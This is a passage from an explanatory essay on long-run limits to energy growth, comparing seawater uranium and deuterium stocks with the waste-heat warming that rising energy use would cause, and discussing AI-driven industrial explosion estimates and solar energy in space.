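| Deuterium in the sea | 1.7 × 10³¹ | 27 billion years | 1,940 years | 880 years | 685 years |

The sea's deuterium holds nearly 50,000 times as much energy as its uranium, but if energy use grew 2.3% a year, the deuterium would last only 470 years longer. Use grows tenfold every century at that rate, so a stock ten times as large lasts about 100 years more. Doubling the stock adds 30 years. Breeder reactors, which get 167 times as much energy from uranium, would add about 220 years.

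Slower growth makes much more difference. Cutting growth from 2.3% to 1% a year would make the sea's uranium last 450 years longer, almost as much time as the deuterium would add. Errors in the estimated stocks also have little effect on the dates, because the time until a fuel runs out depends on the logarithm of its stock. If the true amount of deuterium were half the estimate, it would run out 30 years earlier.

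At 2.3% growth, about half of the fuel would be burned in the last 30 years. When a stock runs out, power has reached *P + gE*. For seawater uranium, that is 260,000 TW, about one and a half times the sunlight that reaches the Earth. For deuterium it is 12 billion TW, and the Earth's surface would have to be at about 4,300 °C to radiate that much heat. Nobody could burn the fuel on Earth that fast, so the later dates in the table only show how long the fuel would last if heat were not a limit.

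### Petroski and Wood's scenarios

Petroski and Wood ask how much energy a civilisation would need for its supply to be practically limitless. They start with ten billion people each using about 10 kilowatts, as Americans do, or 100 TW in total. In one scenario energy use stays at that level, and in another it grows by 3% a year.

A stock of 10²⁴ joules would supply 100 TW for about 300 years. With 3% growth it would last roughly 80 years, by which time power would have reached 1,000 TW. A stock of 10²⁵ joules would last around 3,000 years at 100 TW, but under two centuries with 3% growth. The formula gives 150 years. Petroski and Wood also describe a middle course, in which 10²⁵ joules supports a gradual rise to 1,000 TW over about 1,000 years. (Steady exponential growth to that level would use up the fuel in about 800.)

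They consider 10²⁵ joules enough for every scenario of interest, because in the growth scenario it would last until energy use reached about 10,000 TW. They doubt that people could use much more than that on Earth, since it starts to approach the 170,000 TW that arrives from the Sun. More fuel would therefore be of little use to a civilisation whose energy use grew by 3% a year. The sea's uranium holds 36 times as much energy, but in the same scenario it would last only 120 years longer.

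Petroski and Wood imagine a civilisation using 10,000 TW that controls the weather and turns deserts into farmland. It might have to control the weather, because using that much power would warm the planet a great deal.

### Why releasing heat warms the planet

The Earth gains heat from sunlight and loses it almost entirely by radiating infrared to space. Sunlight delivers 1,360 watts to each square metre that faces the Sun directly. The Earth's surface has four times the area of the disc it presents to the Sun, so the average is 340 watts per square metre. Clouds, air and ground reflect about 30% of this, and the Earth absorbs the remaining 240 or so watts per square metre.

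A warm body radiates energy in proportion to the fourth power of its absolute temperature. The Earth's temperature therefore settles where

240 + q = σT⁴.

Here *q* is the heat that people release per square metre, *T* is the temperature in kelvins and σ is a constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸. When *q* is zero, *T* is 255 kelvins, or −18 °C. Greenhouse gases absorb infrared and keep the surface about 33 °C warmer, at 15 °C. Murphy's *Limits to economic growth* (2022) simply adds this 33 °C to the calculated *T*.

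Fossil fuels and nuclear fuels both add to *q*, because their energy would otherwise have stayed in the fuel. Nearly all of it ends up as heat, including the part that first becomes electricity. The exceptions, such as light that escapes to space, are tiny.

At present *q* is about 0.04 watts per square metre, while Balbi and Lingam cite 2.7 for the greenhouse gases people have added. Skeptical Science's *Greenhouse warming 100 times greater than waste heat* puts the ratio at 60–100 to 1. So for now, replacing coal with reactors would slow global warming. Waste heat also stops when people stop using the energy, whereas much of the carbon dioxide from burning coal stays in the air for centuries.

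### How much warming at each level of power?

At 10,000 TW, Murphy's equation gives about 5 °C of warming, while Catling and colleagues estimate 15 °C. The results differ because Murphy keeps the greenhouse effect fixed. But warmer air holds more water vapour, a greenhouse gas, and melting ice exposes darker ground and sea. Catling and colleagues' estimate is the better guide because it includes such feedbacks.

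| Thermal power | Added heat (watts per square metre) | Warming without feedbacks | Warming with feedbacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 TW | 0.04 | 0.01 °C | 0.03 °C |
| 100 TW | 0.2 | 0.05 °C | 0.15 °C |
| 1,000 TW | 2.0 | 0.5 °C | 1.5 °C |
| 10,000 TW | 19.6 | 5 °C | 15 °C |

Over thousands of years the warming would be greater, because ice sheets would shrink and vegetation would shift. Catling and colleagues estimate the long-term response at more than 1 °C per watt per square metre, or more than 20 °C of warming at 10,000 TW.

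These are global averages, but people release most of their heat on land, especially in cities, so some regions would warm long before waste heat mattered much to the planet as a whole. Balbi and Lingam check their model against a set of climate simulations for the year 2100 in which the continental United States and western Europe are each assumed to release 1.2 watts per square metre. In those simulations, waste heat alone warms the two regions by about half a degree.

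The choice of an unacceptable level of warming is partly a matter of judgement. Balbi and Lingam take 6 °C as a first danger point, because ecological models suggest that a rapid rise of that size could cause biodiversity to collapse worldwide. They also cite work finding that a rise of 12 °C would make large areas too hot for humans and most other mammals to survive. With feedbacks included, energy use of about 4,000 TW would cause 6 °C of warming, and about 8,000 TW would cause 12 °C. This would add to any warming from greenhouse gases.

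In *Entropy and the Limits to Growth*, Kümmel (2024) sets a much lower "heat barrier" of about 300 TW. He argues that this much heat would probably change the climate even without extra greenhouse gases. By the figures above, it would warm the planet by about 0.4 °C, which is noticeable but hardly an ultimate limit. The 1.5 °C of warming at 1,000 TW would be serious, though less than many forecasts of warming from carbon dioxide. A sensible range for the heat limit is therefore 1,000 TW to a few thousand.

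### When would growth make the Earth too hot?

Murphy calculated that energy use growing by 2.3% a year would bring the Earth's surface to the boiling point of water in just over 400 years. He chose 2.3% because it gives a tenfold increase every century, close to the historical trend. He uses the calculation to argue that past growth can't continue, and UC San Diego's *The Outer Limits* stresses that it is neither realistic nor a prediction. Murphy expects growth to end much sooner, because it relied on a rising population and a one-time supply of fossil fuels.

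Heat would endanger people well before the surface boiled. Abbot and Malani instead use a *runaway greenhouse* as the limit. Beyond a certain amount of heating, evaporating water traps heat faster than the planet can shed it, and the oceans boil away. In climate models, this happens when the Earth receives 10% to 21% more sunlight than it does now. Heat from energy use would have the same effect at about 12,000 to 26,000 TW, which 2.3% annual growth would reach in around 300 years.

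Abbot and Malani also consider a world whose population stops growing while income and energy efficiency keep rising at past rates. Energy use would then grow by only 0.53% a year. They estimate that a runaway greenhouse would be 1,500–2,000 years away, although their formula gives 1,300–1,440.

The astrophysicist Eric Chaisson estimated slower warming than Murphy did. Balbi and Lingam cite his published result as about 10 °C in 350 years if present trends continue. The blog post *limits to clean energy* (2008) describes his argument and gives 450 years for the same warming at 1% growth. That is too soon, because 1% growth would raise energy use from 20 TW to only 1,800 TW in 450 years and cause less than 3 °C of warming. Reaching 10 °C would take about 580 years at 1% growth, or 250 at 2.3%. Chaisson concluded that the heating seemed "unavoidable within the next millennium", which is true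 for any steady growth of 1% or more.

In *Waste-Heat and Economic Growth in the Very Long Run* (2025), the economists Curtis and Lugauer put the danger much sooner. In their model, waste heat warms the Earth by 1–2 °C by 2100. But at the growth rates they assume, energy use in 2100 would be only three to four times today's, which would cause about 0.1 °C of warming. Their model probably overstates the effect of waste heat because they set it to reproduce today's temperature without any greenhouse effect. Its figures for 2100 therefore don't give us a reason to expect waste heat to matter this century.

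### The limits on one timeline

The table shows how soon energy use would reach each limit if it grew steadily from 20 TW. The temperatures include feedbacks but leave out warming from greenhouse gases.

| What happens | Years at 1% growth | Years at 2.3% growth |
|---|---|---|
| 100 TW: ten billion people use as much as Americans do | 160 | 70 |
| 300 TW: Kümmel's heat barrier | 270 | 120 |
| 720 TW: the sea's uranium reaches MacKay's collection rate | 360 | 155 |
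| 1,000 TW: 1.5 °C of warming | 390 | 170 |
| 4,000 TW: 6 °C of warming | 530 | 230 |
| 7,200 TW: ocean mixing can bring no more uranium to the surface | 590 | 255 |
| 10,000 TW: 15 °C of warming | 620 | 270 |
| 12,000–26,000 TW: runaway greenhouse | 640–720 | 280–310 |
| The sea's uranium runs out | 870 | 410 |
| The sea's deuterium runs out | 1,940 | 880 |

At 2.3% growth, the civilisation would reach 10,000 TW after about 270 years, having used only 4% of the energy in the sea's uranium. Heat would stop it long before it ran out of fuel. Even if the planet warmed only a third as much as Catling and colleagues expect, it would reach each temperature just 48 years later, still well before the uranium was gone.

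The rate at which uranium can be collected from seawater could, however, limit energy use before severe warming does. After about 155 years of 2.3% growth, energy use would exceed what uranium collected at MacKay's rate could supply. Collecting all the uranium that currents bring to the surface would delay this by only another century. After that, any additional power would have to come from fuel in rock or from deuterium, which is much easier to collect quickly.

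Fuel would run out first if the technologies for using it failed. At 2.3% growth, breeders using only today's identified uranium would exhaust it in about 140 years, when power use would be nearly 500 TW. Once-through reactors would exhaust the sea's uranium in 190 years, even if people could collect it fast enough, and by then waste heat would have warmed the planet by about 2.4 °C.

Very slow growth could also change the order. A civilisation that starts at power *P* reaches a heat limit *L* before its fuel runs out if the stock is larger than

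(L − P)/g.

With *L* at 10,000 TW, the sea's uranium meets this condition at any growth rate above about 0.09% a year. At that rate energy use doubles only every 800 years, so almost anything people would normally call growth reaches the heat limit first. If energy use instead levelled off at 1,000 TW, it would stay below the heat limit, and the sea's uranium would run out after about 11,000 years.

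### Why sunlight adds less heat than nuclear power

Solar panels collect energy that has already reached the Earth. Most of it would have warmed the ground anyway, so using it first to run a factory adds little heat. Wind and water power also use energy that would soon have turned into heat. According to *limits to clean energy*, Chaisson accepted this point and left energy from sunlight, wind, waves and tides out of his warming estimate.

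Panels do add some heat when they are darker than whatever they cover, because they absorb light that would have gone back to space. Balbi and Lingam express this as

added heat = [(A − Aₚ)/(1 − Aₚ)] × power collected,

where *A* is the fraction of sunlight that the Earth reflects and *Aₚ* is the fraction that the panels reflect. The Earth reflects about 0.3, so perfectly black panels would add 0.3 watts of heat for each watt they collected. Nuclear power adds a full watt for each watt of thermal power.

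That comparison assumes panels that turn all the light they absorb into useful energy. Typical panels turn about 20% of sunlight into electricity and reflect perhaps 10%. On bright desert, which reflects about 40%, they would add roughly 1.5 watts of heat for each watt of electricity. Over dark forest they would add about 0.25 watts, and over open water they might even cool the planet slightly. A nuclear plant that turns a third of its heat into electricity adds 3 watts of heat for each watt of electricity. If extra heat were limited to 1,000 TW, reactors could supply about 330 TW of electricity, desert panels about 670 TW, and panels on darker ground several times as much. More efficient panels would increase solar's advantage, because they need less area for the same electricity.

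Land area, rather than fuel or heat, limits solar power. Do the Math calculates that panels with 20% efficiency covering all land would supply about 7,000 TW. Supplying 1,000 TW would mean covering a seventh of the land, an area larger than Russia. Catling and colleagues consider that intolerable for ecosystems, since people already occupy or manage over half of ice-free land. They also doubt that wind, tides and geothermal energy could sustain 1,000 TW. They prefer fusion because its plants need so little land, although it would release far more new heat.

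Floating solar panels would ease the shortage of land, but heat would still limit how much energy they could supply. Perfectly black panels covering the whole planet would collect about 170,000 TW. The Earth would absorb about 43% more sunlight than it does now, well beyond the 10–21% increase that triggers a runaway greenhouse effect in climate models.

Solar power might therefore allow a civilisation to use several times as much electricity as nuclear power could, but steady growth would soon use up the difference. At 2.3% growth a year, a ceiling three times as high takes only 48 years longer to reach. *Limits to clean energy* assumes people could use at most a tenth of the sunlight the Earth absorbs. Energy use would reach that ceiling in about 560 years at 1% growth, or 180 years at 3%.

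### Could people reflect sunlight to make room for the heat?

Mirrors in space, or bright particles high in the atmosphere, could reduce the sunlight the Earth absorbs. Offsetting 1,000 TW of waste heat would require a cut of only 0.8%, but offsetting 10,000 TW would require about 8%, which would leave less light for crops, forests and solar panels. The cooling wouldn't match the heating in each place, so cities and industrial regions would still be warmer than before, while the oceans and polar regions might cool, and rainfall would probably shift.

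Abbot and Malani argue that reflecting sunlight would not let growth continue, because even blocking all of it would only marginally delay the temperature limit. In Murphy's model, complete darkness would delay boiling by 17 years. It would delay a runaway greenhouse by longer, 75–105 years at 2.3% growth. Plants could not live without sunlight, so any practical amount of reflection would gain less time than these figures.

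Reflecting sunlight would be more useful to a civilisation that had stopped growing. If its energy use levelled off at 1,000 or 2,000 TW, it could in principle offset its heat indefinitely with a modest cut in sunlight. It would have to maintain the mirrors or particles for as long as it used that much energy.

### Could the Earth radiate more heat?

Petroski and Wood mention two other ways to deal with the heat. One is to raise the Earth's emissivity, or how readily it radiates heat at a given temperature. Special coatings on the ground would do little, because most soil, water and vegetation already emit infrared nearly as well as possible. The atmosphere holds the heat back, so people would have to remove greenhouse gases from it.

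Returning carbon dioxide to its pre-industrial level would let about 2 more watts per square metre escape, enough to offset 1,000 TW of waste heat. Halving that level would offset about 2,000 TW more, but many plants would then be close to starving for lack of carbon dioxide. Water vapour causes more of the greenhouse effect than carbon dioxide does, but the oceans would soon replace any that was removed. Removing greenhouse gases might therefore offset about 3,000 TW at most.

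The other suggestion is to put the heat into the deep ocean or solid rock. The ocean is large enough to delay warming but not to prevent it. Adding heat at 10,000 TW would warm the whole ocean by 1 °C every 18 years, and the heat would eventually return to the surface. Heat moves through rock so slowly that storing much of it underground would need an enormous network of pipes, and the rock would also eventually become too hot to absorb more.

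### Moving industry off the Earth

Generating power in space and sending it to Earth would help only a little. The power stations' waste heat would stay in space, so each watt of electricity would add about one watt of heat to the Earth, compared with about three from a reactor. At 2.3% growth, this would again delay the heat limit by about 48 years. Chaisson did not count collectors in space as renewable because the energy they send down would still heat the Earth. Catling and colleagues also question whether people could send 1,000 TW or more to the surface reliably and safely.

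To escape the heat limit, people would have to use the energy in space as well. Abbot and Malani point out that moving industry there could be enough, even if nearly everyone stayed on Earth. Ten billion people on Earth using as much energy as Americans do would release 100 TW of heat and cause only about 0.15 °C of warming. Energy use on Earth could then stay at that level while industry in space kept growing.

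Those factories would still have to get rid of their heat, which they could do in a vacuum only by radiating it. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*, a speculative essay about the heat from computing, expect data centres in orbit to need radiating fins of several square kilometres. A flat radiator at 27 °C gives off about 920 watts per square metre, counting both sides, so an industry using 1,000 TW would need roughly 1.1 million square kilometres of radiators. Radiators at 700 °C would need less than 1% of that area, but electronics and many other machines can't run that hot. Rockets also release heat on Earth, so Zhu and Zhu note that each data centre would have to run long enough to keep more heat off Earth than its launch produced.

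In space, fuel could again run out before heat became a problem. If industry there relied on fuel from Earth, it would use up the sea's deuterium in 880 years at 2.3% growth. It would have little reason to do so, because the Sun gives off as much energy in one second as all the sea's uranium contains, and in about 12 hours it gives off as much as the deuterium contains. Do the Math calculates that growth at 2.3% from present use would require the Sun's entire output in about 1,350 years.

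Civilisations may never grow that far. *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2024) examines ten scenarios for human technology 1,000 years from now, and in all of them people use less energy than is available from sunlight in the region they occupy. *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2025), from the same series, includes a scenario with 1% annual growth and suggests that thermodynamics may prevent full use of that sunlight. The 2024 study also argues that a civilisation could spread through space without a matching rise in energy use, contrary to the assumption behind all these timelines.

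## Could energy scarcity still limit long-run expansion?

If energy use kept growing at historical rates, waste heat would stop that growth on Earth within a few centuries. The economy might still expand after that by getting more value from each joule or by moving into space. It might reach the heat limit much sooner if machines could build more machines without human labour.

### Can an economy grow when its energy use does not?

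Murphy thinks economic growth must end not long after energy growth does. In Do the Math's *Can Economic Growth Last?*, he notes that the world economy has grown faster than energy use since about 1950. Part of the difference comes from efficiency, which he estimates has improved by about 1% a year. But many machines can't improve much further. Electric motors already turn about 90% of their electricity into motion. About two-thirds of US energy goes through heat engines, such as power stations and car engines, whose efficiency can't exceed

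1 − (temperature of the surroundings ÷ temperature of the hot part),

with both temperatures in kelvins. A power station running at 1,500 kelvins could reach 80% at most, and real ones reach 30–40%. Murphy expects society as a whole to gain about another factor of two, which would take 70 years at the present pace. Even a factor of four would take only 140.

After that, growth would have to come from activities that need little energy, such as finance, fashion and psychotherapy. In Murphy's example, energy use levels off while the economy keeps growing by 5% a year. By 2100 these activities make up 98% of the economy, leaving 2% for food, manufacturing and energy. He finds this absurd, because everyone still has to eat, and farmers would not work for an ever smaller share of everyone else's income.

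Murphy adds an argument about prices in Do the Math's *Exponential Economist Meets Finite Physicist*, which reconstructs a dinner conversation with an unnamed economist, though he admits that he remembers his own side better. If energy became very cheap, one person could buy all of it and stop all other activity, so other people would bid the price up. Spending on energy therefore can't fall below some share of the economy, perhaps 1%. Once spending reached that floor, Murphy argues, any further growth would raise energy prices in proportion and amount to inflation.

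Noah Smith, an economist who trained as a physicist, replies on his blog Noahpinion that everyone also needs air, which is free and in fixed supply, yet nobody corners the market because anyone who tried would drive up the price he paid. This is a good answer to the idea that one buyer could take all the energy, but air is free only because there is plenty for everyone. Once heat limited energy use, people would compete for a scarce supply, and energy might stay expensive.

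Expensive energy would not necessarily stop growth, though. Suppose people always spend 5% of their income on a fixed supply of energy, and better medicine and software double their real incomes. The price of a joule then doubles relative to other goods, and people are still better off. A rise in one price relative to others is different from a fall in the value of money, although Murphy treats the higher energy price as inflation.

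Growth would stall if each new good or service needed its own share of the fixed energy supply. Whether this happens depends mainly on how easily knowledge and equipment can replace energy. *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023) quotes the economist Charles Jones as writing that growth depends on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". Jones was writing about automation, but the same reasoning supports Murphy if energy is hard enough to replace.

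The economist at the dinner suggested that people could enjoy mansions and weekends in Paris virtually, using very little energy. Murphy replied that a supercomputer at his university used 5 megawatts, 50,000 times as much power as a human body, and that some people would refuse to live virtually. Smith answers that average living standards can rise even if the few who refuse gain nothing. Today's computers are also a poor guide to how efficient computing can become, since a human brain runs on about 20 watts.

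Smith agrees with Murphy that energy use can't grow forever, but objects that economists never assumed it would, because "long-term growth" in their models usually covers only a few decades. One of his teachers labelled 100 years "very long term". Murphy accepts that people could keep improving their lives on a fixed energy supply, but he calls this development rather than growth and doubts that it could continue at 2% a year.

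Much of the disagreement is therefore about what "growth" means. The rest is about how much value people could eventually get from each joule. Growth of 2% a year for 300 years would multiply income by 380. If energy use stayed flat and efficiency contributed a factor of four, the value of each unit of useful energy would still have to rise 95-fold. No economy has grown for centuries on flat energy use, so neither side can cite a precedent. But a ceiling on energy use would not mean poverty. If ten billion people shared 1,000 TW, each would have 100 kilowatts, ten times what the average American uses now.

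### How fast could power plants multiply?

A power plant's *energy payback time*, *T*, is the number of years it takes to repay the energy used to build it. As with Pearce's energy cannibalism, construction uses *g* × *T* of the output of a fleet growing by a fraction *g* a year. That share can't exceed 1, so

g ≤ 1/T.

Schneider and Gill's figures imply that a reactor takes about 1.5 years to produce as much energy as was used to build it. If reactors supplied energy only for building more reactors, their number could double about once a year. Today's solar panels take roughly a year to produce the energy used to make them, which would allow a doubling every eight months.

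Construction delays lower these rates. If builders use the energy an average of *L* years before a plant starts up, the plants producing that energy have to come from a smaller, earlier fleet, and the limit becomes

g × T × e^(gL) ≤ 1.

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, points out in *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) that builders commit materials gradually, so the average delay, *L*, is about half the construction time. For a reactor that takes 6–12 years to build, *L* is 3–6 years. That limits growth to 20–28% a year, or a doubling every 2.4–3.5 years. If reactors took 22 years to build, as India's new breeder did, the limit would be about 14% a year.

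The fuel needed to start new reactors limits fission even more. Breeders produce only enough extra fuel for the fleet to grow about 6% a year. To grow faster, it would have to start additional breeders on enriched uranium, and each breeder of 3 gigawatts thermal would need about 1,700 tonnes of natural uranium to make its first load. Collecting all 2.8 million tonnes of uranium that ocean currents bring to the surface each year would start 1,650 breeders, or 5 TW of new power. That would expand a 20 TW fleet by 25%, but a 1,000 TW fleet by only 0.5%. Deuterium–tritium fusion plants would have a similar problem, because each needs a large initial load of lithium-6. An economy that doubled every year or two would soon have to rely mainly on solar power or deuterium-only fusion.

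### What do the industrial explosion studies conclude?

Today, a company that builds a second factory also has to find people to work in it. If robots could do all the work, including making more robots, the economy could grow as fast as its equipment could copy itself. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar call this kind of growth an industrial explosion in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), published by Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI.

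Davidson and Hadshar expect AI to expand physical production in three stages. AI systems would first direct human workers, which might raise output about tenfold. Robots would then replace the workers, and eventually very small machines would do the building. They make two rough estimates of how quickly the number of robots could double at first. The first uses US manufacturing, which produces about $2.6 trillion of value a year with $5.4 trillion of equipment and buildings. At that rate it could produce as much capital as it already has in about two years, or less with better management. In the second, a robot costs $100,000 and does $240,000 of work a year, so it would pay for itself in five months, though the cost of building new factories quickly would lengthen this. Both estimates suggest a doubling time of around a year.

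Binder reaches a similar figure with much more data. He uses US government tables of what each of about 400 industries buys from the others, along with data on how much equipment each industry needs and how fast that equipment wears out. From these he calculates the fastest possible growth if industry reinvested all its output, assuming full automation but no other new technology. The table gives his results for factories that run around the clock except for realistic downtime.

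| Assumptions | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| Fossil fuels at present costs | 0.9 years |
| Fossil fuels, with oil and gas five times as costly to extract | 1.2 years |
| All energy from nuclear power, at projected 2030 costs | 1.4 years |
| All energy from solar power and batteries, at projected 2030 costs | 1.5 years |
| Costlier mining and energy, with construction delays | 1.2 years |
| The same, with part of the output going to consumers | 2.2 years |

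The nuclear and solar rows leave out construction delays, which would slow reactors much more than solar panels. In a later summary, *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) puts the doubling time without fossil fuels at closer to two years than one. He expects cheap oil to run out once the economy has grown severalfold, but thinks other minerals would last much longer. Growth would start slowly because the present economy makes too few machine tools and robots. In his model, electricity generation takes about four years to double and another two to double again.

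Better technology could speed this up. Binder has also designed a minimal solar power system for an economy with plenty of robot labour, and found that it could double within weeks, according to Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026). Such an economy could use flimsy equipment, since a panel that takes only days to generate the energy used to make it doesn't have to last for decades. A commenter on *The Industrial Explosion* notes that duckweed, a floating plant, can double in a day or two on sunlight, so physics doesn't require solar equipment to take a year to generate the energy used to make it. The same commenter expects fusion to outperform solar power if extremely capable AI systems work on it.

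Davidson and Hadshar expect energy, not raw materials, to limit how many robots the Earth could support. They suppose that robots use 5% of the sunlight reaching the planet, or 10,000 TW. That would run 100 trillion robots at 100 watts each, about what a human body uses.

Generating 10,000 TW of electricity is probably too much for a habitable planet. Solar panels with 20% efficiency would have to cover 1.4 times the Earth's land area to produce it. Reactors producing the same amount would release about 30,000 TW of heat, enough to cause a runaway greenhouse effect. A limit of 1,000 TW would still allow ten trillion robots, or more than a thousand for every person alive.

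### How soon would a fast-growing economy reach the heat limit?

If an economy's energy use doubled every year, it would rise from 20 TW to 1,000 TW in less than six years. The table shows the earlier timeline with faster growth, again assuming that all the energy adds heat to the Earth, as nuclear energy does.

| What happens | 2.3% growth | 15% growth | Doubling every two years | Doubling every year |
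|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy use reaches 1,000 TW | 170 years | 26 years | 11 years | 6 years |
| Energy use reaches 4,000 TW | 230 years | 35 years | 15 years | 8 years |
| Energy use reaches 10,000 TW | 270 years | 41 years | 18 years | 9 years |
| The sea's uranium runs out | 410 years | 76 years | 35 years | 19 years |
| The sea's deuterium runs out | 880 years | 147 years | 66 years | 34 years |

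Waste heat still limits growth before fuel does at every one of these rates. But the ocean takes decades to warm fully, so a civilisation that doubled its energy use every year could pass 10,000 TW before it felt most of the warming from its first 1,000 TW. It would therefore have to rely on forecasts of warming to decide when to stop growing.

*The Kelvin Limit* (DSHR's Blog, 2026) describes how Robert Nachtrieb and Steven Smith apply the growth of AI data centres to Murphy's boiling-point calculation. AI's electricity use has grown by about 15% a year over the last five years, and they find that at that rate the Earth would reach 100 °C in 67 years. However, this implies a 22,000-fold increase, which would lead to boiling only if it started from at least 10 TW. AI used about 0.05 TW in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's electricity. If only AI's electricity use grew by 15% a year, boiling would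 take 35–40 years longer. AI would still use more than 1,000 TW in about 65 years, so 67 years is a reasonable estimate for dangerous warming, though not for boiling.

The economist Naudé (2026), in *The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered*, expects thermodynamics to end economic growth in less than 400 years, or about 26 years after the invention of an artificial superintelligence. The shorter estimate assumes that the superintelligence would cause explosive growth and that growth would still require more energy.

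### Is yearly doubling believable?

Binder's calculation depends on machines doing every job in the industrial chain, from mining to repairs. He accepts that full automation may never happen, but regards that as a question about technology rather than economics. If people still had to do one task in twenty, he argues, workers freed from the other nineteen could move to it, and output could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. If energy use also grew 20-fold, it would reach 400 TW, so needing people for even a small share of the work could stop growth before heat did.

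Computer chips could also limit growth, because chip factories are slow to build. In the discussion under *AI Industrial Takeoff*, one commenter says many people expect chips to hold growth back. Binder replies that chips make up only a small share of the equipment a robot economy needs. Elsewhere, commenting as djbinder, he concedes that growth could slow a lot if AI needed a thousand times as much computing as he assumes, though he expects costs to keep falling.

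It is also unclear who would want all this output. The Foundation for American Innovation argues that if owners spent all their income on building more equipment, production would exceed consumption and profits would collapse. Binder thinks competition would keep them investing anyway, since a country that stopped would soon fall far behind its rivals in wealth and weapons. That makes rapid growth plausible even without enough consumers, but such growth depends on governments and companies choosing to compete.

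The foundation also cites research showing that new ideas are getting harder to find, with US research productivity halving every 13 years. This trend matters little for Binder's yearly doubling, which needs no new ideas beyond those required for automation. It is a stronger objection to doubling in days or weeks. Davidson and Hadshar base that possibility partly on costs falling as production grows, and partly on how fast animals multiply. Fruit flies can double in number in days and rats in about six weeks. Epoch AI considers comparisons with animals weak evidence, because nobody knows whether they apply to machines. Davidson and Hadshar call their work a rough research note and warn that one slowly improving type of equipment could hold back the rest.

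The history of technology gives little reason to expect growth this fast. In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, a debate about AI and growth, one participant notes that earlier transformative inventions did not cause explosive growth, and that a sudden influx of intelligence was not the reason some countries grew very quickly.

Vasco Grilo, who reposted a podcast interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026), comments that Binder has shown that an industrial explosion is possible but has said very little about how likely it is. This seems fair, because the physical calculation makes doubling every year or two hard to rule out but can't show whether full automation will come or whether people would allow such growth.

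### How do Earth's fuels compare with the Sun?

The Sun gives off 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, or about 380 trillion terawatts. The table shows how long the Sun takes to release as much energy as each fuel contains.

| Fuel | Energy (joules) | Time the Sun takes to release as much |
|---|---|---|
| Recoverable fossil fuels | 10²³ | 0.0003 seconds |
| Uranium in the sea | 3.6 × 10²⁶ | About 1 second |
| Lithium-6 in the sea | 5.5 × 10²⁷ | 14 seconds |
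| Thorium and uranium in the continents | 1.2 × 10³¹ | 9 hours |
| Deuterium in the sea | 1.7 × 10³¹ | 12 hours |

Nearly all this sunlight misses the Earth. A billionth of it would come to about 380,000 TW, twice what reaches the Earth. To catch that much, collectors at the Earth's distance from the Sun would need a total area a little over half that of the Earth's surface. They would take about 30 years to receive as much energy as the sea's uranium contains, and 1.4 million years to receive as much as its deuterium contains. A society able to build them would have little reason to bring fuel from Earth, at least for industry near the Sun.

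Launching the collectors would take little energy compared with what they would produce. Lifting a kilogram clear of the Earth's gravity takes at least 6.3 × 10⁷ joules. A panel that weighed a kilogram per square metre and turned 20% of sunlight into electricity would produce that much in under three days. If real rockets used ten times as much energy, the panel would take about a month to produce it. Factories that used material from the Moon or asteroids could avoid most of this launch energy, but people would have to build them first.

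Carl Shulman, who researches the long-term effects of AI, thinks waste heat is the hardest limit on growth on Earth and expects it to push industry into space. In the interview *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI* (Wiblin and Harris, 2024), he estimates that the rest of the solar system has about two billion times as much solar energy and capacity to shed heat as Earth.

Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg described in detail how people could take planets apart and use self-copying probes to settle other star systems. They argued that humanity could, within decades, launch a project to colonise the whole reachable universe. Epoch AI considers this a striking example of detailed engineering work about the future, but warns that hardly anyone has estimated how long it would take to develop such technologies, including a Dyson sphere, a vast set of collectors surrounding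 a star. Sunlight in space is plentiful, but we can't infer from that how quickly people could learn to collect it.

### Where would nuclear fuel still matter?

Sunlight weakens with the square of the distance from the Sun. The table shows the area of 20%-efficient panels needed to supply a gigawatt of electricity at different distances.

| Location | Sunlight (watts per square metre) | Panel area for 1 gigawatt |
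|---|---|---|
| Earth's orbit | 1,360 | 4 square kilometres |
| Jupiter | 50 | 100 square kilometres |
| Neptune | 1.5 | 3,300 square kilometres |
| 1,000 times as far out as Earth | 0.0014 | 3.7 million square kilometres |

A reactor of the same power would need roughly 2 square kilometres of radiators at 27 °C to shed its waste heat, wherever it was. Solar panels can therefore compete near the Earth, but a reactor would probably be better for a settlement near Neptune. Thin mirrors could concentrate sunlight so that fewer panels were needed, though the mirrors would have to cover at least as much area.

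Ships travelling between stars have even less sunlight. If a rocket could turn all its fuel's energy into exhaust motion, the exhaust would move at about 4% of the speed of light with fission and about 9% with the full deuterium chain. A ship whose starting mass was 63% deuterium could use that chain to reach 4.4% of the speed of light and still have enough fuel to stop. It would reach the nearest star in about a century. Real engines would do worse, partly because neutrons carry off energy in all directions. A powerful laser near the Sun could push a ship without using the ship's fuel, but the ship would still need a way to slow down and a source of power during the journey.

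Such ships would not have to get their deuterium from the Earth. Jupiter is mostly hydrogen, and roughly 23 of every million hydrogen atoms there are deuterium. The planet therefore holds about 6 × 10¹⁹ tonnes of deuterium, over a million times as much as the Earth's ocean. Fusing all of it would release as much energy as the Sun emits in some 1,700 years.

Jupiter's strong gravity makes it hard to extract deuterium from the planet. Lifting a kilogram of material away from its cloud tops takes about 1.8 × 10⁹ joules. That is tiny compared with the energy in a kilogram of deuterium, but each kilogram of deuterium is spread through about 30,000 kilograms of gas. Lifting all that gas would use around 15% of the energy the deuterium could release, so it would be better to separate the deuterium first, in a plant floating in the atmosphere. Uranus would be an easier source because its gravity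 is much weaker.

Deuterium could be collected from comets without descending into a deep gravity well. Comet ice typically contains at least as much deuterium per tonne as seawater, and in some comets about three times as much. At the seawater concentration, fusing the deuterium in a tonne of ice would yield as much heat as burning nearly 500 tonnes of coal. A comet one kilometre across might hold 130 million tonnes of ice, enough to supply a gigawatt of heat for 50,000 years. That could sustain small settlements far from any star, provided they could fuse deuterium without an outside supply of tritium.

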